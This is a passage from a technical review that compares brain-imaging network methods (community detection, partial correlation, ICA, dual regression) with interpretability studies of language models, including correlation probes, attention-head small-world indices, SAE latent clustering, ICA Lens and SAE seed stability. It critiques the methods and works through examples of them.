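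Yeo and colleagues' clustering algorithm needs the number of networks in advance. To choose it, they repeatedly split the points at random into two halves and checked whether clustering one half predicted the clusters in the other. The results were comparatively stable with 7, 10, 12 or 17 networks. They reported a coarse map with 7 networks and a fine one with 17, and wrote that they did not know whether a single correct number exists. The 7 networks are the visual, somatomotor, dorsal attention, ventral attention, frontoparietal control, limbic and default networks. The finer map mostly subdivides them.

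Yeo and colleagues made separate maps from two sets of 500 people, and 97.4% of the points fell in the same network in the 7-network maps and 97.0% in the 17-network maps. Changing the threshold to 5% or 15% had little effect. This agreement is impressive, but an artefact can also replicate. The 7-network map groups the auditory cortex with the somatomotor cortex. These areas face each other across a deep fold, so the scanner may have blurred their signals together. The team could not tell from their data whether the link was real.

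*Functional Network Organization of the Human Brain* (Power, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) presents the other map. The researchers built one graph from 264 areas and another from individual voxels, and left short-distance links out of the voxel graph because they might be artificial. Many of the communities matched known brain systems, but others had no established function, and the researchers could only suggest what they might do.

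Language models have a problem similar to the short-distance one. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so coordinate 300 after one layer includes the value of coordinate 300 from the layer before. The two values will usually correlate, even if the layer between them has little to do with either. A graph that spans several layers of the residual stream needs a correction for this, or its communities may consist of the same coordinates repeated across layers.

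Averaging over people hid detail. Braga and Buckner (2017), in *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, scanned four people 24 times each. The default network consisted of two separate networks, which lay side by side in at least eight zones of the cortex. Only one was coupled to the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory. If the border between two such networks varies slightly from person to person, averaging over many people will blur them into one. The single default network seen in group maps may therefore not exist in any individual.

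A single language model doesn't have this alignment problem, because unit 300 is the same unit in every text. Researchers can average correlation matrices over thousands of texts without mixing up different units. Averaging may still merge groups of units that act together in some texts and separately in others.

### Correlation, connection and cause

Functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between the activity in two places. It is easy to confuse with structural connectivity, which means physical links (nerve fibres in a brain, weights in a model), and with causal connectivity, which means that changing the activity in one place changes it in another. Functional connectivity can arise without either of these.

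Let Z be a signal that drives both X and Y:

X = 0.8Z + 0.6E₁
Y = 0.8Z + 0.6E₂

Z, E₁ and E₂ are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, so X and Y also have a variance of 1. X and Y each have a correlation of 0.8 with Z. The correlation between X and Y is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although neither affects the other. A threshold of 0.5 would leave a link between them.

Partial correlation removes what X and Y share with Z:

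r(X,Y | Z) = [r(X,Y) − r(X,Z) r(Y,Z)] / √[(1 − r(X,Z)²)(1 − r(Y,Z)²)]

In the example, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0, so the false link disappears. In brain imaging, *Specific and segregated changes to the functional connectome* used partial correlations in 843 people and found twelve networks that correspond well to those in earlier work. Indirect links between the measured regions therefore probably don't fully explain the familiar networks.

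Partial correlation solves only part of the problem, because it can't remove the effect of a driver that nobody recorded. It also can't distinguish a common driver from a step in a chain, since controlling for Z gives zero both when Z drives X and Y and when X acts on Y through Z. It can even create a link between unrelated X and Y. If Z is their sum, the partial correlation of X and Y given Z is −1, because once Z is fixed, a higher X requires a lower Y.

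Common drivers matter even more in a language model than in a brain. The neurons in one MLP layer are not connected to one another. They all receive the same vector from the residual stream, so every correlation among them comes from that shared input. The input also determines their values completely, so removing its whole influence would leave nothing to correlate. Two correlated neurons may still work together, for instance if a later layer combines their outputs, but their correlation is not evidence that it does.

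Shilov and colleagues built the graph from causal effects rather than correlations. On 10.3% of held-out prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. The studies below start from activity, so they need another way to deal with common drivers.

### Predicting performance from a correlation matrix

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the correlations inside a model predict how well it predicts a text. They ran models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on about 10,000 web texts each, with 256 to 1,024 tokens per text. For each text, they computed a matrix of correlations between the coordinates of the residual stream at a given layer. They then trained a probe, a simple predictive model, to estimate the text's perplexity from the whole matrix. Perplexity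 is higher when the model predicts the tokens less well.

On texts held out from training, a linear probe on GPT-2's correlation matrices explained 85% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 40% for a linear probe on the activations. Using a small neural network instead raised the figure for the matrices to 91% but didn't raise the figure for the activations. Results were similar for the smallest Pythia and Qwen models. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the links, the matrices still explained more than 60%. They conclude that the correlations hold much richer information about performance than the activations do.

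The comparison favours the correlation matrix, though, because the probe on correlations had hundreds of times as many inputs. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 coordinates, which form 294,528 pairs. A fairer baseline would also include how much each unit varied within the text. Without it, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from relationships between units.

Accurate prediction also doesn't show that the graph contains modules. If all the correlations in a matrix were equal and rose together as texts got easier, a probe could predict perplexity perfectly from any one entry, but the matrix would have no groups. The text itself affects both the correlations and perplexity. Repetitive text, for example, is easy to predict and makes many units repeat the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues write that they have not yet identified modularity in their graphs and that whether it exists is an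 open question.

Zheng and colleagues found hubs, units with unusually strong links to many others. In two Qwen models, nearly 40 of the 50 strongest hubs in the average matrix were also hubs in every text when each text was checked separately. They call this a default network, by analogy with the brain.

To test whether the hubs matter, the researchers zeroed 1% of the units in a middle layer of five Qwen models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Zeroing random units changed accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the units with the highest activations reduced it by at least 20%, and zeroing hubs reduced it by 45% to 70%. If these percentages are relative to each model's original accuracy, zeroing the hubs left all five models close to the 25% expected from guessing.

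The controls make this strong evidence that the hubs are important. But a functional module should make a distinct contribution to behaviour, and an ablation that destroys everything can't reveal one. The hubs may also be units with massive activations, whose few extreme values can dominate a correlation.

More specific differences were small. Zheng and colleagues averaged the matrices for each of ten exam subjects and correlated the averages. Every pair correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with each other but below 0.95 with law. They also found a unit in Qwen2.5-0.5B they call a "STEM neuron". Fixing its value changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and technical subjects as in social science. However, they found it by trying units one after another, and the unit with the largest difference among several hundred will look specialised partly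 by chance. Testing it on new questions would show how much of the difference remains.

### Attention heads as a small-world network

In a small-world network, the neighbours of a node tend to be neighbours of each other, and yet short paths connect distant nodes. Studies have linked this pattern in brain networks to higher intelligence. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, looked for it among attention heads. Their small-world index is

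SWI = (C/C_rand) × (E/E_rand)

C measures how often two neighbours of a head are linked to each other, and E, the efficiency, is the average over all pairs of heads of 1 divided by the length of the shortest path between them. Values labelled "rand" come from rewired graphs in which each head keeps its number of links. An index above 1 means the heads are more clustered, or closer together, than in the rewired graphs.

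Huang and colleagues recorded each head's activity while the model answered 400 abstract reasoning problems, so the recordings were not task-free. They averaged each head's activity over the tokens of the answer, scored how similar each pair of heads was across problems, and kept the top 25% of pairs as links.

Among six Llama and Qwen models, those that assigned higher probability to the correct answers also had a higher index. On the easier problems, the index ranged from 0.92 for Llama-3.2-1B to 1.82 for Qwen3-14B. Larger models also have more heads, which could by itself affect the index. Comparing checkpoints of a single model, Pythia-6.9B, avoids this problem. Between an early checkpoint and the last one, its index rose from 0.68 to 1.01 on the easier problems and from 0.46 to 1.19 on the harder ones. These values are uncertain, and the 0.68 has a reported standard deviation of 0.85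 over three seeds. Pythia's index was below 1 for most of training, which means less small-world structure than in the rewired graphs. The evidence that the index is associated with performance is stronger than the evidence that language models in general are small-world networks.

The similarity score may also distort the graph. A head's activity is a vector, so Huang and colleagues found the combinations of coordinates in two heads that correlate most strongly, then summed the transformed correlations. Heads whose activity varies in more directions have more terms in the sum, so they may score as similar to every other head. With only 400 problems, the best combinations from two unrelated heads that each varied in 100 directions could also reach a correlation of about 0.87 by chance.

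The choice of threshold may also have influenced the findings. Huang and colleagues tried several link densities and settled on 25% because it gave a consistent comparison across model families. This is understandable, but it makes the consistency of the results less surprising. The findings would be more convincing if the same association appeared at 5%, 10% and 40%.

They also applied Louvain to the graph. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89% of the most important quarter of heads concentrated their links in few communities, compared with 37% of the rest. They tested the idea by pruning models, or removing a share of their weights, while protecting such heads and the layers that contained many of them. When a standard method removed 70% of Qwen3-8B's weights, perplexity was 71.1 if every layer lost the same share. Protecting both layers and heads lowered it to 52.6, but protecting heads alone raised it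 to about 97.6, so the communities of individual heads were not a useful guide without the layer scores.

### Clusters of SAE latents

The best-known attempt to find brain-like regions among SAE latents is *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025, first circulated in 2024). They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2b and ran 50,000 documents through the model. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Their main measure of association was the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of two binary variables. They then sorted the latents into what they call lobes using spectral clustering, which divides nodes into a set number of groups according to their links.

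With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures of association tested.

Li and colleagues tested whether latents in the same lobe have similar directions in the model's activation space. They compared the real data with shuffled labels and with random directions, and the real data differed by 954 and 74 standard deviations respectively. So latents that are active in the same documents do tend to point in similar directions. But the test doesn't show that the lobes are modules. It also doesn't show that the latents naturally form two or three groups, because spectral clustering always returns as many groups as the researcher requests.

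The lobes also match document types, so they may reflect the corpus as much as the model. Without ablation, it is unclear whether the latents in a lobe perform any function together.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) links latents in different layers that are active together into a graph, divides the graph into components and ablates each one. The method uses prompts about particular concepts and relations, such as the word "love" in a given language, so it is not task-free. For most concept-relation pairs, only a few components had significant effects when ablated. The important ones for "love" corresponded either to the word or to the language. Some co-active groups are therefore functional, but co-activity alone isn't enough to identify them.

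Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, shows the gap more clearly in models trained on gene activity instead of text. Kendiukhov grouped co-active latents in two such models and found 141 communities in one and 76 in the other, many with a recognisable theme such as cell division or immune signalling. Ablating a single latent mostly affected the genes associated with it. Kendiukhov then compared the latents with laboratory experiments that suppress one gene at a time. The latents responded in a way specific to a transcription factor's known targets for only 3 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that control other genes. The models had learned which genes are active together, but very little about which genes control others.

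### Influential neurons for rare words

*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of modularity with a null model. It concerns rare tokens, which language models predict poorly. In the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and of Pythia models, Liu replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's error changed. For rare tokens, the 15 to 20 most influential neurons stood out from the rest, and Liu then asked whether they formed modules.

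Liu correlated the neurons' activations over 1,000 contexts, kept correlations with an absolute value above 0.1, and ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times to find the best division. The modularity score treated positive and negative correlations separately. For comparison, Liu repeated the analysis on 100 random groups of neurons of the same size.

| Model | Excitatory group | Inhibitory group | Random groups |
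|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Spectral clustering gave a similar result, 0.08 for the influential neurons and 0.07 for random ones. There is therefore no reason to think the influential neurons are more modular than any others, although a Q of 0.11 might have looked like weak modularity without the last column for comparison.

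Liu concludes that processing of rare tokens is distributed rather than modular, but the test doesn't quite establish this because it measures whether the influential neurons split into smaller communities among themselves. If all 20 formed one tight module, Q would be near zero. To detect such a module, the analysis would also need to compare these neurons' average correlation with each other to their average correlation with the rest of the layer. Both averages are easy to calculate from the same recordings.

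### Separate groups or a continuum

In these studies, correlations within a model are far from uniform. A small share of the links carries much of the information, and some patterns recur across many texts. Zheng and colleagues' hubs are the clearest example, and they support the premise that task-free activity has a stable organisation. None of the studies establishes that correlated activity divides a language model into separate groups. The units could instead vary gradually, like the ring of 100 nodes, in which case an algorithm would still divide them into groups, but the boundaries would be arbitrary.

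The findings are also hard to compare because each study built its graph differently. Zheng and colleagues used all the correlations and then as few as 1% of them, Huang and colleagues kept 25%, and Liu kept every correlation stronger than 0.1. Li and colleagues chose two and three clusters, whereas Yeo and colleagues had looked for numbers of clusters that gave stable results.

Replication is easier to test in language models than in people. Yeo and colleagues needed 1,000 volunteers to show that their networks replicate, whereas a researcher can record a model on as much new text as necessary. The same groups should reappear across a range of thresholds, cluster numbers and kinds of text, and Q should be higher than in shifted data. If the borders between groups move with every change of setting, a gradient describes the data better.

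## Independent components: how the decomposition works and what it assumes

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats the activity of each voxel or unit as a sum of contributions from several sources, so one unit can belong to several networks, whereas community detection places it in a single group. *Auditory Hallucinations and the Brain's Resting-State Networks* lists two advantages of ICA over seed maps: nobody has to choose a seed, and one analysis gives many networks. But ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent, and its components can be misleading where that assumption fails.

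### Why uncorrelated signals can still be mixtures

Let x be the list of signals recorded at one moment, such as the activations of all units at one token. ICA assumes

x = As

where s lists the strengths of the sources at that moment, and the mixing matrix A sets how strongly each source affects each unit. Placing all the moments side by side gives X = AS. The researcher has only X and must work out both A and S.

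Sources are independent if the strength of one gives no information about the strength of another. This is a stronger condition than zero correlation. If u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² are uncorrelated, although u determines u².

Suppose two units each record a mixture of the same two sources:

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂
x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂

Each source is zero on 90% of tokens and equally likely to be √10 or −√10 on the rest, so it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

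ICA first centres the data by subtracting each unit's average. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds uncorrelated combinations of the units in order of variance. The covariance matrix of the two units is AAᵀ = [5 4; 4 5], and its eigenvectors give the combinations x₁ + x₂ = 3(s₁ + s₂) and x₁ − x₂ = s₁ − s₂. These are uncorrelated, but each contains equal amounts of both sources. A researcher who stopped here would report one network that includes both units equally and another that gives them opposite signs, and neither would describe how the signals arose.

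The next step, whitening, rescales the PCA combinations so that each has a variance of 1:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

For any number of units, the formula is z = E^(−1/2)Vᵀ(x − x̄), where the columns of V are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and E holds its eigenvalues. Apart from signs, the sources are now only a rotation away, since (z₁ + z₂)/√2 = s₁ and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 = s₂. But correlations can't reveal which rotation is right. The covariance of z is the identity matrix I, and every rotation R leaves it unchanged:

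Cov(Rz) = RIRᵀ = I

To choose among the rotations, ICA uses the shape of the distributions. A mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a Gaussian bell curve than the signals themselves, so ICA looks for the directions that are least Gaussian. One measure is excess kurtosis, which is E[y⁴] − 3 for a signal y with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is zero for a Gaussian signal and positive for one that is usually near zero with a few large values. Each source in the example has an excess kurtosis of 0.1 × 100 − 3 = 7. The mixture y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ has

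7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This is 7 when y is one of the sources and falls to 3.5 at 45°, where the PCA combinations lie.

If both sources were Gaussian, the excess kurtosis would be zero at every angle, and no other measure would identify the right angle either. The joint probability density of two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, so a plot of the data is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. ICA can therefore separate the sources only if at most one of them is Gaussian.

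### The search for directions

The most common algorithm is FastICA, which Liu, Gao and colleagues applied to MLP outputs. It starts from a random direction w in the whitened data and repeats two steps:

w ← E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)]w
w ← w/‖w‖

The function g is the derivative of a function G whose average differs between Gaussian and non-Gaussian signals. A popular choice is G(u) = log cosh u, which makes g the hyperbolic tangent. Extreme values affect the average of this G less than they affect kurtosis.

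With g(u) = u³, the kurtosis version, the example is easy to follow by hand. Let w₁ and w₂ be the amounts of the two sources in the current direction. The first step turns them into 7w₁³ and 7w₂³, and the second scales them back to length 1. Cubing widens the gap between a larger and a smaller number, so the larger share soon takes over:

| Step | Share of source 1 | Share of source 2 |
|---|---|---|
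| Start | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.389 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.0004 |

Equal shares would stay equal, so a search that began exactly at a PCA combination would never leave it. A random start avoids this.

To find several components, FastICA updates all the directions together and makes them perpendicular again after each round. If the rows of W are the directions, the update W ← (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W makes them perpendicular. The algorithm stops when the directions no longer change, apart from their signs.

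The source strengths are then S = WZ, where Z is the whitened data, and the mixing matrix is A = VE^(1/2)W⁻¹. When each signal comes from one unit, each row of S is a component's time course and the matching column of A is its map. The first map in the example is (2, 1), because source 1 contributes twice as much to unit 1 as to unit 2.

The weights that recover a source from the units differ from the entries of A. In the example, s₁ = (2x₁ − x₂)/3. Unit 2 has a negative weight here, even though source 1 raises its activity, because the formula has to cancel the contribution of source 2. Anyone who read these weights as a map would wrongly conclude that source 1 suppresses unit 2. The entries of A are rarely exactly zero, so researchers keep only those above a threshold, and the list of units in a network depends on that threshold.

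### What the data leave undetermined

Doubling a source and halving its column of A gives the same X, as does reversing the sign of both. Researchers fix the scale by giving every source a variance of 1, but the sign remains arbitrary, so a network with positive weights in one run may have negative weights in the next. The components also have no natural order, whereas PCA sorts its components by variance. Component 3 of one run may not resemble component 3 of another, so researchers must match components across runs by similarity.

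The researcher also chooses the number of components. Standard ICA can return at most one per signal. To get fewer, the usual software keeps the PCA combinations with the highest variance and discards the rest before searching for independent directions. This step may remove a source that is weak but clearly non-Gaussian.

This may affect a finding by Liu, Gao and colleagues, who reduced thousands of units to ten components. They report that most units in the resulting networks lay in the deeper layers, which they take to mean that functional connectivity is more pronounced there. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that residual stream vectors grow longer from layer to layer. If MLP outputs grow too, the ten combinations of units with the highest variance will be weighted towards deep layers regardless of how the units there are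 connected. Scaling every unit to the same variance before the reduction would show how much of the pattern remains.

The independence assumption is also a problem when the true sources are correlated, because whitening still forces the components to be uncorrelated. For example, ICA can't return a pure French component and a pure cooking component from the collection of French recipes and English news, because the two would be correlated. At least one must be a blend. Changing the text can therefore change the components as well as the correlations between them.

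### Independence across space or across tokens

In the equation X = AS, the rows of X can be either voxels or moments, and this choice determines which part of the result has to be independent.

| | Spatial ICA | Temporal or token-wise ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of X, the mixed signals | Images or tokens | Voxels or units |
| Columns of X, the samples | Voxels or units | Images or tokens |
| Columns of A | Time courses | Component maps |
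| Rows of S, assumed independent | Component maps | Time courses |

Brain researchers nearly always use spatial ICA, mainly because their scans contain far more voxels than images. Judging how far a distribution is from Gaussian takes many samples. A scan with 300 images and 50,000 voxels gives spatial ICA 50,000 samples and temporal ICA only 300. Neighbouring voxels resemble each other, so the effective number of samples is smaller than 50,000, but still much larger than 300.

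Spatial independence is also a plausible assumption for networks that each cover a small part of the brain. Two maps that each include 1% of the voxels and share none have a correlation of only about −0.01. The assumption doesn't limit how strongly their time courses can be correlated, which suits the brain because separate networks may fluctuate together, for instance as a person becomes drowsy.

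Unlike brain scans, language models can easily provide far more samples than coordinates. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 coordinates, and a researcher can quickly record it at a million tokens. This makes token-wise ICA the natural choice, and Liu, Gao and colleagues use it. In the group's later work on model fingerprints, Liu, Ning and colleagues instead used CanICA, a spatial method from brain imaging, to split the activity on ten encyclopedia passages into 64 networks. Both teams call their components "functional networks", although the components satisfy different conditions.

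Token-wise ICA also suits the residual stream better because rotating the stream rotates the maps but leaves the time courses unchanged. This matters because one could rotate a Llama model's residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing any predictions. Spatial ICA could return different networks after the rotation, because its samples are the individual coordinates, which the rotation mixes. Spatial ICA makes more sense for MLP neurons, since σ acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the model.

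### Group analysis and repeated runs

A 2004 study was among the first to apply spatial ICA to resting scans. According to *Brain Connectivity Studies on Structure-Function Relationships*, the components it found were highly consistent within and between people. Christian Beckmann and colleagues helped establish the method in 2005. Most later studies use group ICA, which analyses many people together.

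*Large-scale functional network connectivity mediate the associations of white matter lesions* shows the typical sequence. The researchers reduced each person's scan to 49 principal components, combined the reduced scans, and split the result into 22 independent components. They inspected the component maps and kept 14 as resting-state networks. They then used the group's components to derive a set of maps and time courses for each person.

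The last step is usually dual regression, which consists of two ordinary regressions. Let Y be one person's scan, with a row for each image and a column for each voxel, and let M hold the group maps as rows. The first regression finds how strongly each group map is present in each image, which gives the person's time courses:

T = YMᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

The second fits those time courses to each voxel, which gives the person's own maps:

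M′ = (TᵀT)⁻¹TᵀY

Row 3 of M′ is this person's version of the group's component 3, so no matching is necessary.

Liu, Gao and colleagues followed only the first half of this procedure. After the group analysis, they ran a new ICA on each further text, so several components of one text could match the same template. Dual regression would have given exactly one version of each template per text, even for a text in which the network is absent, so researchers can't use it alone to count how often a network recurs. They would also have to measure how closely each version resembles the template and compare the result with shuffled data.

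FastICA and similar algorithms start from a random point, so two runs on the same data can produce different components. The standard check, a program called ICASSO, repeats the analysis many times and clusters the resulting components. A component is reliable if nearly every run contributes a close match to its cluster. *Verbal Learning and Longitudinal Hippocampal Network Connectivity in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy Surgery* describes 100 such runs, which varied both the starting point and the sample of data. Varying the sample is the stricter test, because a quirk in one recording can make a component reappear from every starting point.

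#### How networks split

The number of components determines how finely ICA divides the brain. Yeo and colleagues' map with 7 networks has one visual and one somatomotor network, while the analysis with 22 components found three visual and two sensorimotor networks. *Insular dysfunction within the salience network is associated with severity of symptoms* uses 75 components, on the grounds that high numbers give components that agree with known anatomical and functional divisions.

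*Shared Characteristics of Intrinsic Connectivity Networks Underlying Interoceptive Awareness and Empathy* justifies its choice of 40 components differently, citing evidence that the number of components matters only if it is smaller than the number of sources. That evidence is reassuring only if the brain has a fixed number of distinct sources. Networks keep splitting into plausible parts as the number of components rises, which suggests instead a hierarchy with no single correct level.

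Not every component is a network. The researchers who chose 40 discarded 11 as noise, such as components that lay mostly in the fluid around the brain, and matched only eight of the remaining 29 to networks in a standard atlas. *Automated regional behavioral analysis for human brain images* describes a well-known analysis of 36 people by Smith and colleagues, in which ten of 20 components counted as major networks because they closely resembled components from a database of task experiments. The selection of networks from task-free data therefore relied partly on task data.

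Studies of language models have used 10 components, 64 components, and in one case as many components as the layer has coordinates. In brain data, the number of components greatly affects which networks are found, so the networks found in these studies are probably not comparable in size or kind.

### ICA Lens

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the most thorough application of ICA to language models so far. Liu and Han wanted a way to take a first look at a model, using little computation, before anyone trains an SAE on it. Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of computation. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2, used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Liu and Han had also noticed that the directions SAEs learn are much less Gaussian than random ones, although the SAE training objective doesn't require this. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions,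 so it might find some of the same structure directly.

They analysed GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they recorded the residual stream at a million randomly chosen tokens from a general text collection whose documents were cut to 1,024 tokens. They ran token-wise ICA separately on each layer and also on the models' input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before any processing.

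#### Why plain FastICA failed

On the raw activations, FastICA converged for only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Liu and Han identify two causes for the failures. Some tokens have vectors far longer than the rest, partly because of massive activations, and these long vectors distort the whitening. The usual stopping rule also requires every component to converge, so a few that keep oscillating can cause a whole layer to fail.

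They divided each activation vector by its length, which raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8. They also added a fallback rule that accepts a layer if 95% of its components have settled and flags the remaining components as unstable. This brought the total to 10, and the two changes together reduced the number of iterations by 21.5%. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

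The first change addresses a real problem with the data, but it discards the length of each vector and makes the components slightly dependent on each other, since a large value in one leaves less room for the others. The second change relaxes the test more than it improves the fit. Convergence is a weak sign of quality in any case. With 1,000 tokens of normalised data, 9 of the 12 layers met the strict rule, more than with a million tokens, although 1,000 are far too few to determine hundreds of components reliably. "Stable" here means that a component stopped changing within one run. Repeating the analysis from new starting points and on new text, as ICASSO does, would be a stronger test.

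#### What the components respond to

Liu and Han checked how much preceding text each component needs. They took the tokens at which a component was strongest, removed the earlier text, and restored it one token at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Many components needed only the token itself, especially in early layers. Others needed more than 11 tokens, the most the test allowed, and were often most common in the middle layers.

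Less Gaussian components tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. This matters when looking for functional modules because ICA favours non-Gaussian directions, and the most extreme of these tend to detect single words. One GPT-2 component for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298, while a component for talk about video games has 31.

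An expert then examined 50 randomly chosen components from each model. Of the 150 components, the expert labelled 127 with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence, and 8 remained unclear. The most common type, with 54 components, responded mainly to particular words, and another 33 components responded to short phrases. A second expert tested the high-confidence labels with pairs of new sentences. For example, the "after" component scored −22.7 in "The puppy ran after the ball" and 1.5 at the corresponding word when "through" replaced "after". The second expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, and rejected none.

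Testing a label on newly written sentences is much better than relying on the examples that suggested it. The score of 127 out of 150 is harder to judge without a baseline, such as the same experts' success with random directions or SAE latents.

The activity of some components over a text looks much like the time course of a brain network. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one GPT-2 component rose at "bank" and stayed active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The SAE latents that Liu and Han plotted for the same sentence mostly peaked at a single token or a short span.

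#### Comparison with SAEs

Liu and Han used two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of evaluations for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept from only a few components or latents. ICA was competitive with public SAEs on this test and consistently better than PCA. Since ICA and PCA both use linear combinations of the same activations, the gap suggests that non-Gaussian directions are more informative than high-variance ones.

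The second test sets to zero the components most associated with one class of text, such as world news, and measures whether this harms a classifier for that class more than classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the public SAEs when a small or medium number of components was removed, but the SAEs narrowed the gap, and sometimes did better, when more were removed. Liu and Han caution that the test is sensitive to its settings. It also measures the effect on classifiers that read the activations, so it doesn't show that the model's own behaviour would change as specifically.

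To see whether the two methods find the same directions, Liu and Han compared each ICA component with its closest SAE latent by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most components had a moderate match, and the examples they chose to represent the middle of the range had similarities between 0.42 and 0.44. The closest of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically reach about 0.15, so the overlap is clearly more than chance, but it is far from a one-to-one correspondence. A GPT-2 component for "water" had a similarity of only 0.10 with its nearest latent, which was inactive at the token where the component was strongest.

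The main limitation Liu and Han acknowledge is that standard ICA can't return more components than the layer has coordinates. They also analysed the contents of the residual stream at each layer, and suggest that future work apply ICA to what each layer adds. The scale of the components matters more for the comparison with the brain. A group analysis reduces tens of thousands of voxels to a few dozen networks, whereas ICA Lens often keeps as many components as there are coordinates. For example, a component for "after" in one layer is much more like an SAE latent than like the default mode network.

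### Sparse autoencoders as a relative of ICA

Lawson and colleagues describe SAEs as ICA with a noise model added. A common type, the TopK SAE, computes

h = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x − b))
x̂ = W_dec h + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x. The latents h correspond to the sources s, and the columns of W_dec correspond to the columns of A.

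An SAE differs from ICA in three ways. Its dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more latents than x has coordinates. An SAE with 16,384 latents on GPT-2's 768 coordinates has about 21 per coordinate. An SAE also requires sparsity instead of independence, so only a few latents are active at once. Finally, it reconstructs x only approximately, whereas ICA with a full set of components can rebuild x exactly. The SAE's dictionary lacks any structure in the part that the reconstruction misses. Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on all layers of a model together, and their reconstructions missed about 9% of the variance in GPT-2 Small and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

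An overcomplete dictionary makes the decomposition ambiguous even if the directions are known. Suppose a dictionary for two units contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activation (1, 1) could be the sum of the first two or √2 times the third. Choosing the sparsest decomposition selects the third direction, because it uses one latent instead of two. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) explain in *Superposition Without Interference?* that how sparse the activity must be for a unique answer depends on how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another. They add that SAE latents tend to be very similar in practice.

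ICA Lens analyses each layer separately. In Lawson and colleagues' SAEs, a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, but the layer varied from token to token. An analysis confined to one layer would capture only part of such a latent's activity.

### Whether the same latents come back

If latents are the model's real parts, a second SAE trained the same way should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. When SAEs with 131,000 latents were trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents appeared under different seeds. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

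Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. A latent counted as present in another SAE if some latent there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they were present in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they were present in at most 5%. The 52% looks better than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and criteria.

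The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and responded more often to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. Longer training didn't eliminate the unstable latents, and their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

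Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in another SAE, but the region of activation space they occupied did. The main directions of that region in one SAE also described the unstable latents of another well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs recovered them almost every time. The other 20 lay in one plane, and their latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two Gaussian sources pose a similar problem, because the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. In such a region, the plane is a better candidate for a stable part of the model than any single latent.

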